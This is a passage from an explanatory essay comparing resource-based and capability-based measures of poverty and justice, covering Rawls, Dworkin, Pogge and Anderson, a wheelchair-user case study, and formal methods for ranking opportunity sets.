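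UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9%, are poor by this standard. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) reports that 971 million people in the same countries live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty.

These totals give only a minimum for the number of people who are poor on one measure but not the other, because they do not show how many are poor on both. In South Asia, 393 million people are poor on the index and 194 million live below $3 a day, so at least 199 million are poor on the index alone. In sub-Saharan Africa the numbers are 616 million and 564 million, which adds at least another 52 million. In the other regions combined, the income-poor outnumber those who are poor on the index by roughly 20 million. So at least 250 million people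 are poor on the index but not in income, at least 20 million are poor in income but not on the index, and the true numbers could be much higher.

The rates of poverty on the index and of income poverty are within ten percentage points of each other in only 12 of the 40 sub-Saharan African countries that Alkire and colleagues examined. In 16 countries, the rate on the index is higher, by as much as 54 points. In the country with the largest gap, at least 54% of people are therefore poor on the index but live on more than $3 a day. In the other 12 countries, income poverty is more common, by up to 39 points.

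A resource count based only on income would misclassify many people by the standard of the index. Conversion factors probably explain some of the gap, since a family cannot buy much schooling where there is no school. But the size of the gap also depends on where one draws the two lines, and an income line of $4 a day would make some of the 250 million income-poor as well. Timing also contributes, because income can change within months, while the index includes schooling that adults missed decades ago and child deaths from the past five years.

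The index also partly measures resources, since it counts electricity, private toilets and household assets. And if Ann and Ben both ate properly, had finished school and lived in decent flats, both would score zero, because the index doesn't record whether a person can get about.

### From what people achieve to what they could do

These surveys record functionings and possessions, not capability sets, so researchers have to infer what people could have done. The inference is reasonable for the worst deprivations. Hardly anyone chooses to lose a child or to be hungry for months, so where these are common, we can conclude that people lack the opportunity to avoid them. The inference is weaker for a household that cooks with wood because it likes the taste, or for a teenager who leaves school against her parents' wishes.

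Good results on the index are harder to interpret than bad ones. A woman whose husband keeps her at home may be well fed and live in a house with clean water and electricity. If he finished primary school, the household does not count as deprived in years of schooling, even if she cannot read. Her household can score zero although she has very little choice about how to live. A score of zero also does not show whether someone has one acceptable way of life open to her or a hundred.

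A functioning can improve because a person's options have shrunk. Anand, Roope and colleagues (2020), in *Disability and multidimensional quality of life*, show in a theoretical model that this happens if people switch strongly enough from activities they have lost to ones they still have. For example, a keen walker who loses the use of her legs may read far more than before. In their survey, impaired mobility was associated with losses across many areas of life, but people with impairments did better on a few functionings. Someone who looked only at those few would wrongly conclude that the impairment had made people freer.

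Survey questions can reduce the problem by asking why people go without. Several items on the Irish list record whether a household went without heating through lack of money, or could not afford to replace worn-out clothes, so a person who likes a cold house or old jumpers does not count as deprived. In this respect the Irish list is closer to Sen's idea than the global index is. But the Irish list covers only what people cannot afford, so it would miss a barrier like the library steps.

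## Can a resource measure take differences between people into account?

A resource measure can to a large extent take differences between people into account, although resourcists disagree about how. Rawls makes room for medical care within the primary goods. Dworkin counts people's bodily and mental powers as resources. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, argues that resourcists can object to institutions that suit only some kinds of body. All three views cover cases that a simple comparison of incomes misses, but each leaves some people without a claim that a capability theorist would give them.

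### Rawls's adjustments

Rawls answered Sen in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He denied that primary goods ignore what people can do. His theory is about citizens who have the two moral powers and the other abilities they need to cooperate in society over a whole life, and primary goods are what such citizens need. Some citizens will still be stronger or cleverer than others, but Rawls did not think this called for compensation as long as everyone has at least the minimum level of these abilities and society satisfies his two principles.

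The difference principle helps some people with modest natural gifts. As Pogge points out, a worker whose talents earn only low pay is likely to be in the group whose position society must improve. But the principle helps her because she is poor. Suppose someone else earns a normal wage but spends a quarter of it on taxis because she cannot walk to the bus. She is not poor by Rawls's measure, so she gets nothing extra.

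Illness and accidents can push people below the minimum for a time. Rawls leaves the response to the legislature because the right amount of care depends on which illnesses are common and what treatment costs, which people choosing basic principles of justice do not know. According to the philosopher Andrew Williams, Rawls wants to restore patients to the level of fully cooperating citizens, provided that the cost does not endanger other essential spending. Two citizens can then have equal shares even if only one ever needs an operation, because both were covered for it.

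Rawls did not go further because he thought comparing capabilities would mean ranking the ends people pursue, which his measure was meant to avoid. Sen rejects this argument, and so does Pogge, even though he is a resourcist. Whether a measure uses resources or capabilities, its neutrality depends on which items are on the list. A list of resources that included performances of Verdi or government by pious Catholics would be partisan, while a list of capabilities such as being well nourished and being able to move about is general.

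Rawls requires a measure that citizens can check in public, which gives his followers a better argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that capabilities are too hard to measure in this way. The objection is fair for whole capability sets but weaker for single capabilities. For example, anyone can see whether a courthouse has a ramp, which is easier than finding out how much money someone keeps abroad.

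The adjustments do little for people with severe and permanent disabilities. Rawls accepted that we have a duty to all human beings, "however severely handicapped", but Williams notes that Rawls had doubts about how much weight this duty carries. Rawls also postponed these cases until he had a theory for the normal ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen warns that a theory built without disabled people may exclude them for good. People with milder needs face a different problem. The woman who pays for taxis is above Rawls's minimum and no doctor can cure her, so the legislature has no reason to help her as part of medical care.

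Rawls's own method may even favour Sen's view. Rawls asks what principles people would agree to in the "original position", a thought experiment in which they do not know their own talents, health or social class. They would want to be able to pursue their aims, whatever those turned out to be. Pogge points out that success depends on health and energy as well as money. People would therefore want anyone with poor health to have more resources to compensate, and they might well choose a capability measure. Pogge himself is not persuaded, because he rejects the original position. He objects that it considers what people end up with but ignores whether institutions caused it. A follower of Rawls cannot make that objection, and some Rawlsians now suggest a measure that combines primary goods and capabilities.

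### Dworkin's auction and insurance market

Dworkin goes further than Rawls by counting health, strength and talent as "personal" resources. He deals first with "impersonal" resources, which are external things such as money and land. He imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each get the same number of clamshells to bid for everything the island contains. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until there is exactly one buyer for each item, and anyone dissatisfied can ask for the auction to begin again.

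The auction makes people pay according to what others give up. If ten survivors want a plot on the beach and only one wants the marsh, the beach will be expensive and the marsh cheap, so the person who likes marshes will have shells left over for something else. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test", which a distribution passes if nobody prefers anyone else's bundle of impersonal resources to her own (Clayton 2000, *The Resources of Liberal Equality*). The survivors all had the same number of shells, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

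"Envy" here means only a preference, and people can pass the test without being equally satisfied. A bundle also includes a person's work, so a woman who nurses the sick for low pay envies a banker only if she would take the banker's job along with the salary.

The auction cannot equalise personal resources such as eyesight, because people cannot transfer them to one another. Dworkin also refuses to let the survivors bid for one another's labour, because a gifted woman would then have to spend so many shells on her own time that she could only afford to do the best-paid work. He deals with personal resources through insurance instead.

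Suppose two people have equal money, face the same risk of going blind, and can buy insurance on the same terms. One buys it, the other does not, and both go blind. Many people would say the uninsured one has no claim to compensation, because she took a gamble. Dworkin calls the result of such a gamble "option luck". Someone who is blind from birth suffers "brute luck", because she never had a chance to insure. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover people would have bought, on average, if they had been equally wealthy and had known how common blindness was but not whether they would be blind themselves. Under his proposal, the state collects the premiums for that cover as taxes and pays the benefits to blind people.

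Suppose that one person in 50 in a city of 100,000 cannot walk. A wheelchair, home alterations and regular taxi fares would cost £10,000 a year for each of them and would get them to most of the places they want to go. A full-time driver and assistant would cost another £50,000 and would get them to a few more. If the insurer has no costs of its own, the annual premium is £10,000 ÷ 50, or £200, for the basic package and £60,000 ÷ 50, or £1,200, for everything. If people would pay the £200 but not the extra £1,000, the state taxes everyone £200, which raises £20 million, and pays £10,000 to each of the 2,000 people who cannot walk.

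Dworkin's scheme has two advantages over Rawls's. It gives disabled people a claim of justice to extra money, even if they earn a normal wage, and it sets a limit on that claim without anyone having to judge how bad it is to be unable to walk. A capability theorist will object that the limit depends on what other people would have paid for, when it should depend on what the disabled person can now do. In the example, the disabled woman still cannot get to some places that others can, yet Dworkin considers her fully compensated.

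Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality*, a set of teaching notes, points out that someone could receive a generous payment and still envy people without her disability, for instance if she cannot work and misses the company and self-respect of a job. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) observes that the average policy might not even cover a disabled person's food, clothing and housing. Dworkin can reply that in some cases no sum of money would remove the envy, and that insurance is the fairest substitute. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means accepting that people will remain unequal in personal resources.

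Cohen thinks that some misfortunes are not shortages of resources. He imagines a man who cannot use his legs and can move his arms well, but feels pain when he moves them. Dworkin can justify giving him a wheelchair, because the man's inability to use his legs is a lack of resources. But since his arms work, Cohen argues, a resourcist could justify paying for painkillers only by treating the pain itself as a lack of resources, and, as Clayton explains, that would give up the distinction between resources and welfare. Capability theorists have less trouble with this case, since Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being able to avoid unnecessary pain.

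### Dworkin's dilemma

Because Dworkin's measure includes personal resources, he and Sen take account of many of the same facts. Pogge thinks they differ only in how they set and justify the amount of compensation. Dworkin goes further in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), arguing that equality of capability is not a separate view because it is either equality of welfare or equality of resources.

Sen writes of being able to achieve things like happiness, self-respect and a part in the life of the community. Dworkin replies that if Sen wants governments to make everyone equally able to achieve these, he is proposing equality of welfare under another name. People's chances of being happy or respecting themselves depend on their tastes, ambitions and temperaments, and a government would have to make up for differences in all of these. Dworkin calls the idea "barely coherent and certainly bizarre",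 and finds the steps it would require frightening. If Sen means only that people's bodily powers and material means should be equally good for pursuing whatever they want, then Dworkin says this is what he himself has been proposing all along.

Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that he had never argued for equal welfare, or even for equal capability to achieve welfare. The two differ because people with the same chance of happiness may not end up equally happy. He also asked why anyone would prefer to describe the aim as equal resources if equal resources and equal capabilities really did coincide. People want resources for what they can do with them, so capabilities would describe the aim more directly.

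Sen's reply works well for the capabilities that matter most in this debate. Being able to board a bus is not a state of satisfaction, since a miserable passenger has that capability as fully as a cheerful one. Dworkin has a stronger case about happiness, which Sen counts as a functioning. On the other half of the dilemma, the insurance example shows that the two views can support different policies. Dworkin would stop at £10,000, whereas someone who wanted disabled people to be as able to get about as everyone else would have a reason to pay for the assistant too.

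Andrew Williams replied to Dworkin in 2002 that people with equal resources, including personal ones, can still have unequal capabilities, for example because of other people's expectations. Suppose a man and a woman have the same health, talents and money, and both want to combine a career with raising children. If nearly everyone expects mothers to stay at home, he can probably do both and she probably cannot.

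Dworkin was not persuaded. Pierik and Robeyns (2007), in *Resources versus Capabilities*, tried to settle the dispute and concluded that the two theories are distinct. They point to people's "social endowments", which include the advantages and disadvantages that come from social norms. These correspond to social conversion factors in Sen's theory. In their view, Dworkin's and Sen's theories differ in how well they can be used to judge the social structures behind such endowments, how far they rely on an idealised picture of society, and whether they give a clear test of which inequalities matter.

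People could in principle insure against belonging to a group that social norms hold back, but a payment to every woman would leave those norms in place, and might even strengthen them by making it easier to stay at home. In *Capabilities, Resources and Systematic Injustice*, Browne and Stears think Dworkin's critics overlook his "principle of independence", which protects people's shares from the effects of prejudice. For example, if some of the islanders despised a minority and bid for land to keep them out of the neighbourhood, the auction would not be fair. They argue that a resourcist who develops this principle can identify structural inequalities between men and women that the capability approach misses.

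The principle works best where people hold a group in contempt. It less clearly covers norms that people hold without ill will, or an architect who put steps in front of a library because it did not occur to him that anyone would need a ramp.

### Pogge and institutions built for some bodies

Pogge returns to something closer to Rawls's measure. He leaves personal resources out, and he thinks Sen exaggerates how much this misses. One of his examples is a fast-food job that pays $900 a month in San Diego and $910 in Alaska. The Alaskan is worse off, because she has to spend more than the extra $10 on warm clothes and heating. Pogge admits that resourcists have neglected such differences, but says they can easily deduct the cost of a heavy coat, as they would the cost of a uniform. They can also recognise that a pregnant woman's share has to feed two. And since infants and old people need different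 things, resourcists can compare what people receive over their whole lives.

Resourcists can also compensate people for disabilities that society helped to cause. Malnutrition and lack of medical care leave many children with lasting physical and mental damage, and Pogge thinks it is more telling to criticise institutions for causing this damage than for failing to compensate its victims. Even a just society benefits from motor vehicles knowing that they will injure some children who never agreed to the risk, so it owes those children whatever it can reasonably do for them. Someone with the same disability from a purely natural cause has a weaker claim.

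Capability sets leave out the causes of a person's lack of capability, and Sen acknowledges a similar limit. He says that a person may lose the same capability either because someone violates her liberty or because of an internal weakness, and that a theory of justice has to treat the two cases differently.

Pogge's most original reply concerns institutions that suit some bodies better than others. A city that uses only lights to tell pedestrians when to cross treats blind people worse than sighted people, and it might compensate them with free guide dogs. Blind people would be owed the dogs because the city had treated them unequally, so if it added audible signals, justice might no longer require the dogs, even if blind people still could not get around as well as others.

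Without looking at capabilities, though, it is hard to tell whether the lights treat people unequally. Blind and sighted pedestrians have the same lights at the same crossings, but the lights are unfair because only sighted pedestrians can use them to cross safely. A resourcist could say that the true resource is a usable signal, but "usable" means that the person can do something with it.

Pogge agrees that resourcists should choose and weigh goods according to what human beings generally need to function. If many people above the poverty line turn out to be malnourished, he takes this as a sign that the line is too low, or that families are not sharing their income equally. He objects only to setting each person's entitlement according to how well she in particular can use resources. His measure therefore requires information about capabilities, even though it does not compare people by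 them.

The disagreement is sharpest over needs that have no social cause. Pogge imagines a man in a harsh environment whose metabolism means he needs 50% more food than each of his five companions. Producing the extra food takes six hours of work a day, so he offers to work one more hour and asks each of the others to do the same. Pogge thinks decent people would make sure the man had enough to eat, but he denies that the man can demand this as a matter of justice. He appeals instead to duties of humanity or solidarity, which may be very strong but, on his account, give nobody a right to what they require. The distinction matters mainly if the companions refuse, because the man then cannot accuse them of injustice. Many readers will find that hard to accept when he would otherwise starve.

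### Stigma and publicity

Pogge also argues, against his opponents, that if justice compensates people for poor natural endowments, officials must rank those endowments. A woman who cannot walk would have to show that she was worse endowed, all things considered, than the taxpayers who would have to help her, some of whom are sickly, forgetful or prone to melancholy. Pogge asks whether even Stephen Hawking, the physicist whose motor neurone disease left him severely disabled, was clearly worse endowed overall. He thinks it is better to see people's natural features as different, without officially ranking them. Many disability groups also reject the label "worse endowed", partly because they fear that others will use it to justify selective abortion or to give disabled people lower priority for scarce medical treatment.

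The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar criticism of Dworkin in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), where she imagined the insulting letters that a government following his theory might send with its compensation. Pogge uses the same device against her, since she also favours a capability measure. He imagines her State Equal Citizenship Bureau writing to "Dear Naturally Disfavored" to explain that they need special benefits because of their inferior endowments.

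His other objection is that nobody could apply the measure in public. Citizens would have to agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure each one, how much each one counts, and how much each natural endowment contributes to the total. Sen replies that people can often agree that one person is better off than another without agreeing on exact weights. Pogge answers that this is not enough for a tax and benefit system, which has to pay each person a definite amount. He adds that capability theorists have no obvious point at which to stop spending. If someone is far below the required level and more spending would still help her a little, justice on their view seems to demand it, whatever the cost to others.

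Anderson defended the capability approach against Pogge in *Justifying the Capabilities Approach to Justice* (2010). Her version is less demanding than the one he attacks. She holds that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens in a democracy, but she would not compensate for natural differences above that threshold. A woman who cannot get into a polling station therefore has a claim simply because she cannot do something every citizen should be able to do. She doesn't have to compare herself with people who are forgetful or tone-deaf, and the problem may be the building. Anderson also argues that a capability measure deals better with discrimination against disabled people, because it covers ends as well as means.

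Setting a threshold for each capability on a fairly short list is a good answer to the charge that capability theorists must rank people's endowments overall. It also makes publicity easier, since a society needs to agree only on the list and the thresholds, not on a total score for every citizen. It does not solve the problem of cost, because no amount of spending can bring some people up to the threshold. Dworkin handles cost better, since his insurance market sets a limit on spending.

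Anderson does not avoid stigma entirely either. In 1999 she suggested that where a liberal society cannot stop people from shunning those they find ugly, it may do best to pay for plastic surgery, an offer that would be hard to word kindly. But Pogge's city also has to find out who is blind before it can give away guide dogs. His policy is less insulting because it is justified by the bad design of the crossings. Anderson can give the same reason whenever the environment is at fault, but not when a person would need help in any environment. In those cases, Pogge avoids the insult by denying that justice entitles the person to help.

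### A wheelchair user in an inaccessible city

One example shows these differences. Maria has been unable to walk since birth, and the cause has nothing to do with how society treated her or her mother. She earns an average wage in the city from the insurance example, where the buses have steps, the stations have no lifts, and most buildings have only stairs at the entrance.

By Rawls's measure, a woman who cannot walk is not among the least advantaged if her income is average. She works, so she is not one of the severe cases that he puts off. Medical treatment might include a wheelchair, but it would not enable her to walk. Her best argument is that freedom of movement, free choice of occupation and the political liberties are all primary goods. A Rawlsian could say that steps at the polling station, or on the buses that people take to work, deprive her of these. This argument would be harder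 to make for a ramp at the cinema.

Dworkin would give Maria £10,000 a year. She could buy a wheelchair and take taxis, but she still couldn't get up the stairs when she arrived. The 2,000 people in her position would receive £20 million a year between them. They might prefer some of it to be spent on ramps and lifts, and an insurance policy could offer that. If it did, people would need less cover for taxis, and both the premiums and the payments might eventually fall. The principle of independence would help Maria only if the stairs were there because of prejudice.

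Pogge would object to the stairs themselves, since the city was built for people who can walk. He would want ramps and lifts, and until they were ready he could justify giving Maria free taxis or a free wheelchair to make up for the unequal treatment. A capability theorist would ask where Maria can go and what she can do there, and would look for whatever combination of wheelchair, building work and personal help gave her the opportunities she lacks. A theorist who followed Anderson would stop when Maria could take part in society as an equal citizen, while one who wanted everyone to be equally able to get about would go further.

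| Measure | A wheelchair | Ramps and lifts | An assistant, once the city is accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls: primary goods | Possibly, as medical care | Where she needs them to vote, hold office or work | No |
| Dworkin: personal and impersonal resources | Yes, from her £10,000 | Only if people would choose this kind of cover | No, since people would not have insured for it |
| Pogge: social resources | Only to make up for the stairs | Yes | No |
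| Anderson: capabilities for equal citizenship | Yes | Yes, wherever citizens need to go | Only if she is still below the threshold |

The table lists what Maria could claim as a matter of justice, and it shows an odd consequence of Pogge's view. He can justify giving her a free wheelchair while the city is full of stairs, because the city then treats her unequally. Once the ramps are in place, that reason disappears, although she cannot use them without a wheelchair. If a car had hit her when she was six, she would still have a claim to one. As things are, Pogge can say that a decent city would provide one out of solidarity, but not that she could demand it as her right.

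## How can sets of options be compared when goals differ or are unknown?

There are at least five ways to compare sets of options, and they often rank the same sets differently, because there is no obvious way to measure a set's size. A capability theorist who says that Maria has fewer opportunities than her neighbours is comparing capability sets, each of which may contain thousands of combinations of functionings. The theorist has to decide whether to count the combinations, judge how good they are, or do both. Judging how good they are requires choosing whose standards to use, since people want different things and may not know what they will want later. Economists have studied the problem since the 1960s, usually calling the sets "opportunity sets" or "menus".

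### Jobs in three towns

Nadia is about to leave school and will move to one of three towns. In Ashby, the only job open to her is teaching. In Barton, she could be a nurse or a carpenter. In Colby, she could teach, collect debts or work in a slaughterhouse, and she would hate the last two. She now prefers working with people, but she may come to prefer working with her hands. The scores out of ten show how good each job would be for her with each of these tastes.

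| Job | Town | If she prefers people | If she prefers working with her hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Ashby, Colby | 9 | 2 |
| Nursing | Barton | 7 | 4 |
| Carpentry | Barton | 2 | 9 |
| Debt collecting | Colby | 1 | 0 |
| Slaughterhouse work | Colby | 0 | 1 |

### Inclusion

The least controversial rule is that a set of options is at least as good as any set it contains. Colby is at least as good for Nadia as Ashby, because she could teach in either town. We can tell this without knowing her tastes, just as we could tell that Ann's capability set was larger than Ben's without deciding how many meals a bus trip is worth.

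However, inclusion leaves most pairs of sets unranked. It can't rank Barton against either of the other towns, because each town in the pair has jobs that the other lacks. The five jobs in the table can form 31 different menus, which make 465 pairs. One menu contains the other in only 180 of these pairs, or 39%. With ten jobs, the figure falls to 11%.

Even this modest rule rests on assumptions. Foster (2010) points out in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of the economic work on the subject, that if a person's mortal enemy does the choosing, more options can only hurt that person. The rule also assumes that extra options don't make the decision too burdensome. In addition, some options depend on what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two spouses with small children, each of whom could take a demanding job only if the other does not. Such a job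 is in both their capability sets, though at most one of them can take one.

### Counting

The simplest way to rank every pair is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible-looking axioms has to do this. They wanted to measure the value of freedom itself, apart from its usefulness for getting what one wants. The ranking must be transitive, and every set must count as at least as good as itself. The axioms are:

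- **No choice.** All sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

The proof is short:

1. Any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Take {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. By the first axiom, {*a*} and {*c*} tie, so by independence {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *b*} tie as well. In the same way, {*b*} and {*d*} tie, so {*c*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} tie. It follows that {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}. Repeating the argument covers larger sets.
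2. An extra option always adds freedom. The second axiom puts {*a*, *b*} above {*a*}, and independence then puts {*a*, *b*, *c*} above {*a*, *c*}, and so on for sets of any size.
3. Suppose *A* has more options than *B*. Remove options from *A* until the two are the same size. What is left of *A* ties with *B*, by step 1, and the whole of *A* is better than what is left, by step 2. So *A* offers more freedom than *B*.

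By this measure, Colby offers Nadia the most freedom and Ashby the least. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive", and their theorem is more useful as a reason to doubt the axioms than as a reason to count options.

Sen objects that adding dreadful options to a set doesn't add real freedom. In an example of his that Foster discusses, one set has three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that are bad, awful and dismal. Counting options rates the two sets as equal. It also rates Colby three times as high as Ashby, although Nadia would never take either of the extra jobs.

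The main problem is the axiom about single options. Under it, Nadia is equally free in a town where she could only teach and a town where she could only work in a slaughterhouse, and independence then extends this tie to larger sets. Foster shows that weakening the other two axioms does not help much. If we require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, and that a set at least as good as another stays so when both gain the same option, the only rankings left count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of two, for example, Barton and Colby tie ahead of Ashby, and with a limit of one, all sets tie.

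One can still defend counting options when nothing is known about their quality. Foster accepts that complaints about what counting leaves out have little force then, but he thinks this situation is unrealistic because we can usually find out something about what people prefer. The count also depends on how finely one describes the options. By a simple count, a shop with 50 equally good brands of washing liquid offers more options than a town with 20 very different occupations. Counting only options that differ in important ways requires deciding which differences are important. AI researchers meet a version of this problem with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect future states, regardless of whether those states are good.

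### The best option

If we know what someone wants, we can judge a set by the best thing in it. Economists call this ranking by "indirect utility". Where *u*(*x*) is the score of option *x*, the value of a set *A* is

*V*(*A*) = max *u*(*x*), for *x* in *A*.

Given Nadia's present tastes, Ashby and Colby are both worth 9 and Barton is worth 7. Adding a bad job to a town's list doesn't change the town's value, so this method avoids Sen's objection to counting. Another good argument for the method is that Nadia can take only one job, and if she knows which one she will take, it is hard to see how the others could make her life go better.

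But the best-option rule ignores choice. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the rule, she is equally well placed whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many good ones. A government that assigned everyone to their favourite job would, on this measure, take nothing from them. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving would also disappear if the person fasting preferred not to eat. The philosopher Patrick Suppes was dissatisfied with the standard approach for a similar reason. In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision* (1987), he argued that people sometimes quite naturally care more about their future freedom to decide than about current expected utility.

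Several economists have tried to combine quality with quantity. One could rank towns by their best job and use the number of jobs to break ties, which puts Colby first, Ashby second and Barton last. If the number of jobs comes first and quality breaks ties, the order is Colby, Barton, Ashby. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only if it does at least as well on both measures. For five options in a strict order of preference, Foster reports that this rule leaves only about 10% of comparisons undecided, compared with 61% under inclusion. Sen proposed comparing the best option in one set with the best in the other, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. That leaves about 15% undecided, but in Nadia's case it oddly ranks Colby above Ashby because Colby has a second and a third option, although both are terrible.

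These combined rankings are easy to construct but hard to justify. As Foster says, they look ad hoc unless someone can explain how options a person will not choose are valuable to her.

### Flexibility

One reason a person might value having more options is that she may not yet know what she will want. The economist Tjalling Koopmans tried to formalise this idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). For example, a planner who doesn't know what people will want to buy in ten years may sensibly build machines that can make many products, even if specialised machines would be cheaper to run.

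*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. A person with known and fixed tastes has no reason to prefer a restaurant that serves steak and fish to one that serves only whichever she likes better. Yet many people prefer the longer menu to either of the shorter ones. Kreps showed that such preferences can make sense. Under his conditions, someone who thinks a set at least as good as all its subsets chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The theorem describes the pattern of her choices and doesn't require her to have any particular tastes in mind.

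Kenneth Arrow applied the idea to freedom in 1995. He argued that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", and proposed valuing a set by how good the person's choice from it can be expected to be. Suppose she may have any of *m* tastes, where taste *j* has probability *p*ⱼ and gives option *x* a score of *u*ⱼ(*x*). Then

*V*(*A*) = *p*₁ max *u*₁(*x*) + … + *p*ₘ max *u*ₘ(*x*),

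where each maximum is over the options *x* in *A*. If Nadia is equally likely to end up with either taste, the calculation for Barton is as follows. If she still prefers working with people, she will choose nursing, which scores 7. If she comes to prefer working with her hands, she will choose carpentry, which scores 9. Barton is therefore worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 9, or 8. In Ashby she will teach whatever happens, so it is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 2, or 5.5. Colby is also worth 5.5, because she would not choose either of its other jobs with either taste.

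Barton does best here because Nadia can wait to find out what she likes before choosing a job. If she had to choose first, Barton's advantage would disappear, since teaching, nursing and carpentry each have an average score of 5.5. Sen has stressed that the right ranking depends on the order of events, and he gives an example in which someone who must choose early may value a safe option that she would otherwise ignore. Nadia's safe option would be nursing. It is never her favourite, but its lowest score is 4, whereas teaching and carpentry could both score only 2.

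The formula gives a complete ranking, which Arrow considered essential for the concept of freedom to have any practical meaning. But it requires two kinds of information that may be hard to get, the first of which is the probabilities. If the chance that Nadia will still prefer working with people is *p*, Ashby is worth 2 + 7*p* and Barton 9 − 2*p*, so Ashby does better if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%.

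The other is a common scale for scores under different tastes. Suppose that Nadia would care much less about her job if she came to prefer working with her hands, so that all the scores in that column were a quarter as large. Ashby would then be worth 4.75 and Barton 4.63, even with equal probabilities. The ranking of the towns has changed, although her order of preference among the jobs has not. Nehring (1999) found conditions under which people who choose between uncertain sets of opportunities must rank them by the expected value of their best choice. This helps to justify the formula for someone who already has such preferences, but an outside observer still can't use it to work out what numbers to put in for somebody else.

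Flexibility also does not capture everything that people value in freedom. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness as a means, and Arrow's formula covers only its usefulness. If Nadia became certain of her tastes, Barton's second job would be worth nothing to her. A devout woman who would never leave her religion loses nothing, by this measure, if the state makes leaving it a crime, though many people would say that she had become less free. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow still gave the flexibility interpretation only mild support and pointed out difficulties in the existing analyses of freedom.

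A government that does not know its citizens' goals can use the same formula. The probabilities then stand for the share of people with each goal, and the formula measures how well people in a given position could do on average. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed for AI agents, also averages the best attainable result over many goals.

### Agreement

Foster's alternative is to rank two sets only when every taste in some range gives the same answer. He introduced the idea, which he calls "effective freedom", in a paper from 1993 that he later issued as *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010). A set *A* offers at least as much effective freedom as *B* if

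max *u*ⱼ(*x*) over *A* ≥ max *u*ⱼ(*x*) over *B*, for every taste *j*.

In words, the best option in *A* is at least as good for the person as the best option in *B*, whichever taste she turns out to have. The definition uses no probabilities, and it depends only on how she would rank the options under each taste, not on how strongly she would prefer one to another.

The number of pairs this method ranks depends on how much the tastes have in common. If there is only one taste, the method ranks sets by their best option, and the ranking is complete. If every order of preference is possible, the ranking is the same as inclusion. In between, the method can rank many more pairs than inclusion does. For example, Sen's set of great, terrific and wonderful options ranks above the set of bad, awful and dismal ones as long as everyone prefers each of the first three to each of the others, even if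 people disagree about which is best.

The method can work even when people disagree about every option. Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some evenings she wants as much dancing and as little fighting as possible, and on others she wants the reverse. Her two rankings of four films are exact opposites. But whatever her mood, she is better off choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between the two in the middle.

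Nadia's possible tastes give a less complete ranking. Ashby and Colby tie, because teaching is the best job in each with either taste. Barton is worse than both if she still prefers working with people and better if she doesn't, so it remains unranked. Foster points out that the agreement ranking puts one set at least as high as another exactly when Arrow's formula does so for all possible probabilities. Arrow's formula doesn't rank Ashby and Barton the same way for all probabilities, because their order changes at 78%.

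| Method | Ashby | Barton | Colby | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Teaching | Nursing, carpentry | Teaching and two others | Colby at least as good as Ashby; Barton unranked |
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 3 | Colby, then Barton, then Ashby |
| Best option, with her present taste | 9 | 7 | 9 | Ashby and Colby tie, ahead of Barton |
| Flexibility, with equal probabilities | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 | Barton, ahead of Ashby and Colby, which tie |
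| Agreement across both tastes | 9 and 2 | 7 and 9 | 9 and 2 | Ashby and Colby tie; Barton unranked |

All five methods rank Colby at least as high as Ashby. Only counting jobs requires us to say that the two jobs she would hate make Colby better. The methods disagree most about Barton, which can rank first, second or last, or have no definite rank.

Foster's partial ranking can be made complete by giving each town a score. The score counts the jobs in the town plus every other job that would never improve on them, whichever taste Nadia has. For Ashby and Colby, this gives teaching, debt collecting and slaughterhouse work, so each scores 3. Barton scores 4, because the better of nursing and carpentry is always at least as good as any job except teaching. Foster shows that this measure is the same as plain counting if every order of preference is possible, and the same as ranking by the best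 option if only one order is possible.

The scores depend on which jobs are on the list. Suppose we add acting and broadcasting, and each scores 8 if Nadia prefers working with people and 1 if she prefers working with her hands. Neither job exists in any of the towns, yet Ashby and Colby now beat Barton 5 to 4. Leaving Barton unranked seems better than ranking it by a method that depends on jobs none of the towns offer.

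For capability theory, agreement is the most promising of the five methods. It can rank Nadia's opportunities without anyone having to know what she will want, and bad options add nothing. But someone has to decide which tastes to include. If we included the tastes of a person who loved slaughterhouse work, Colby would offer more effective freedom than Ashby after all.

For Sen, the options that matter are those people "have reason to value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three interpretations of this phrase. It could mean that a person has concluded for herself that something is valuable, that she would value it after proper reflection or public discussion, or that it is valuable whether or not she ever thinks so. The third interpretation would probably produce the narrowest range of preferences and the most complete ranking. But adopting it would also come closest to telling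 people how to live, which Sen wants to avoid.

### Weighing one capability against another

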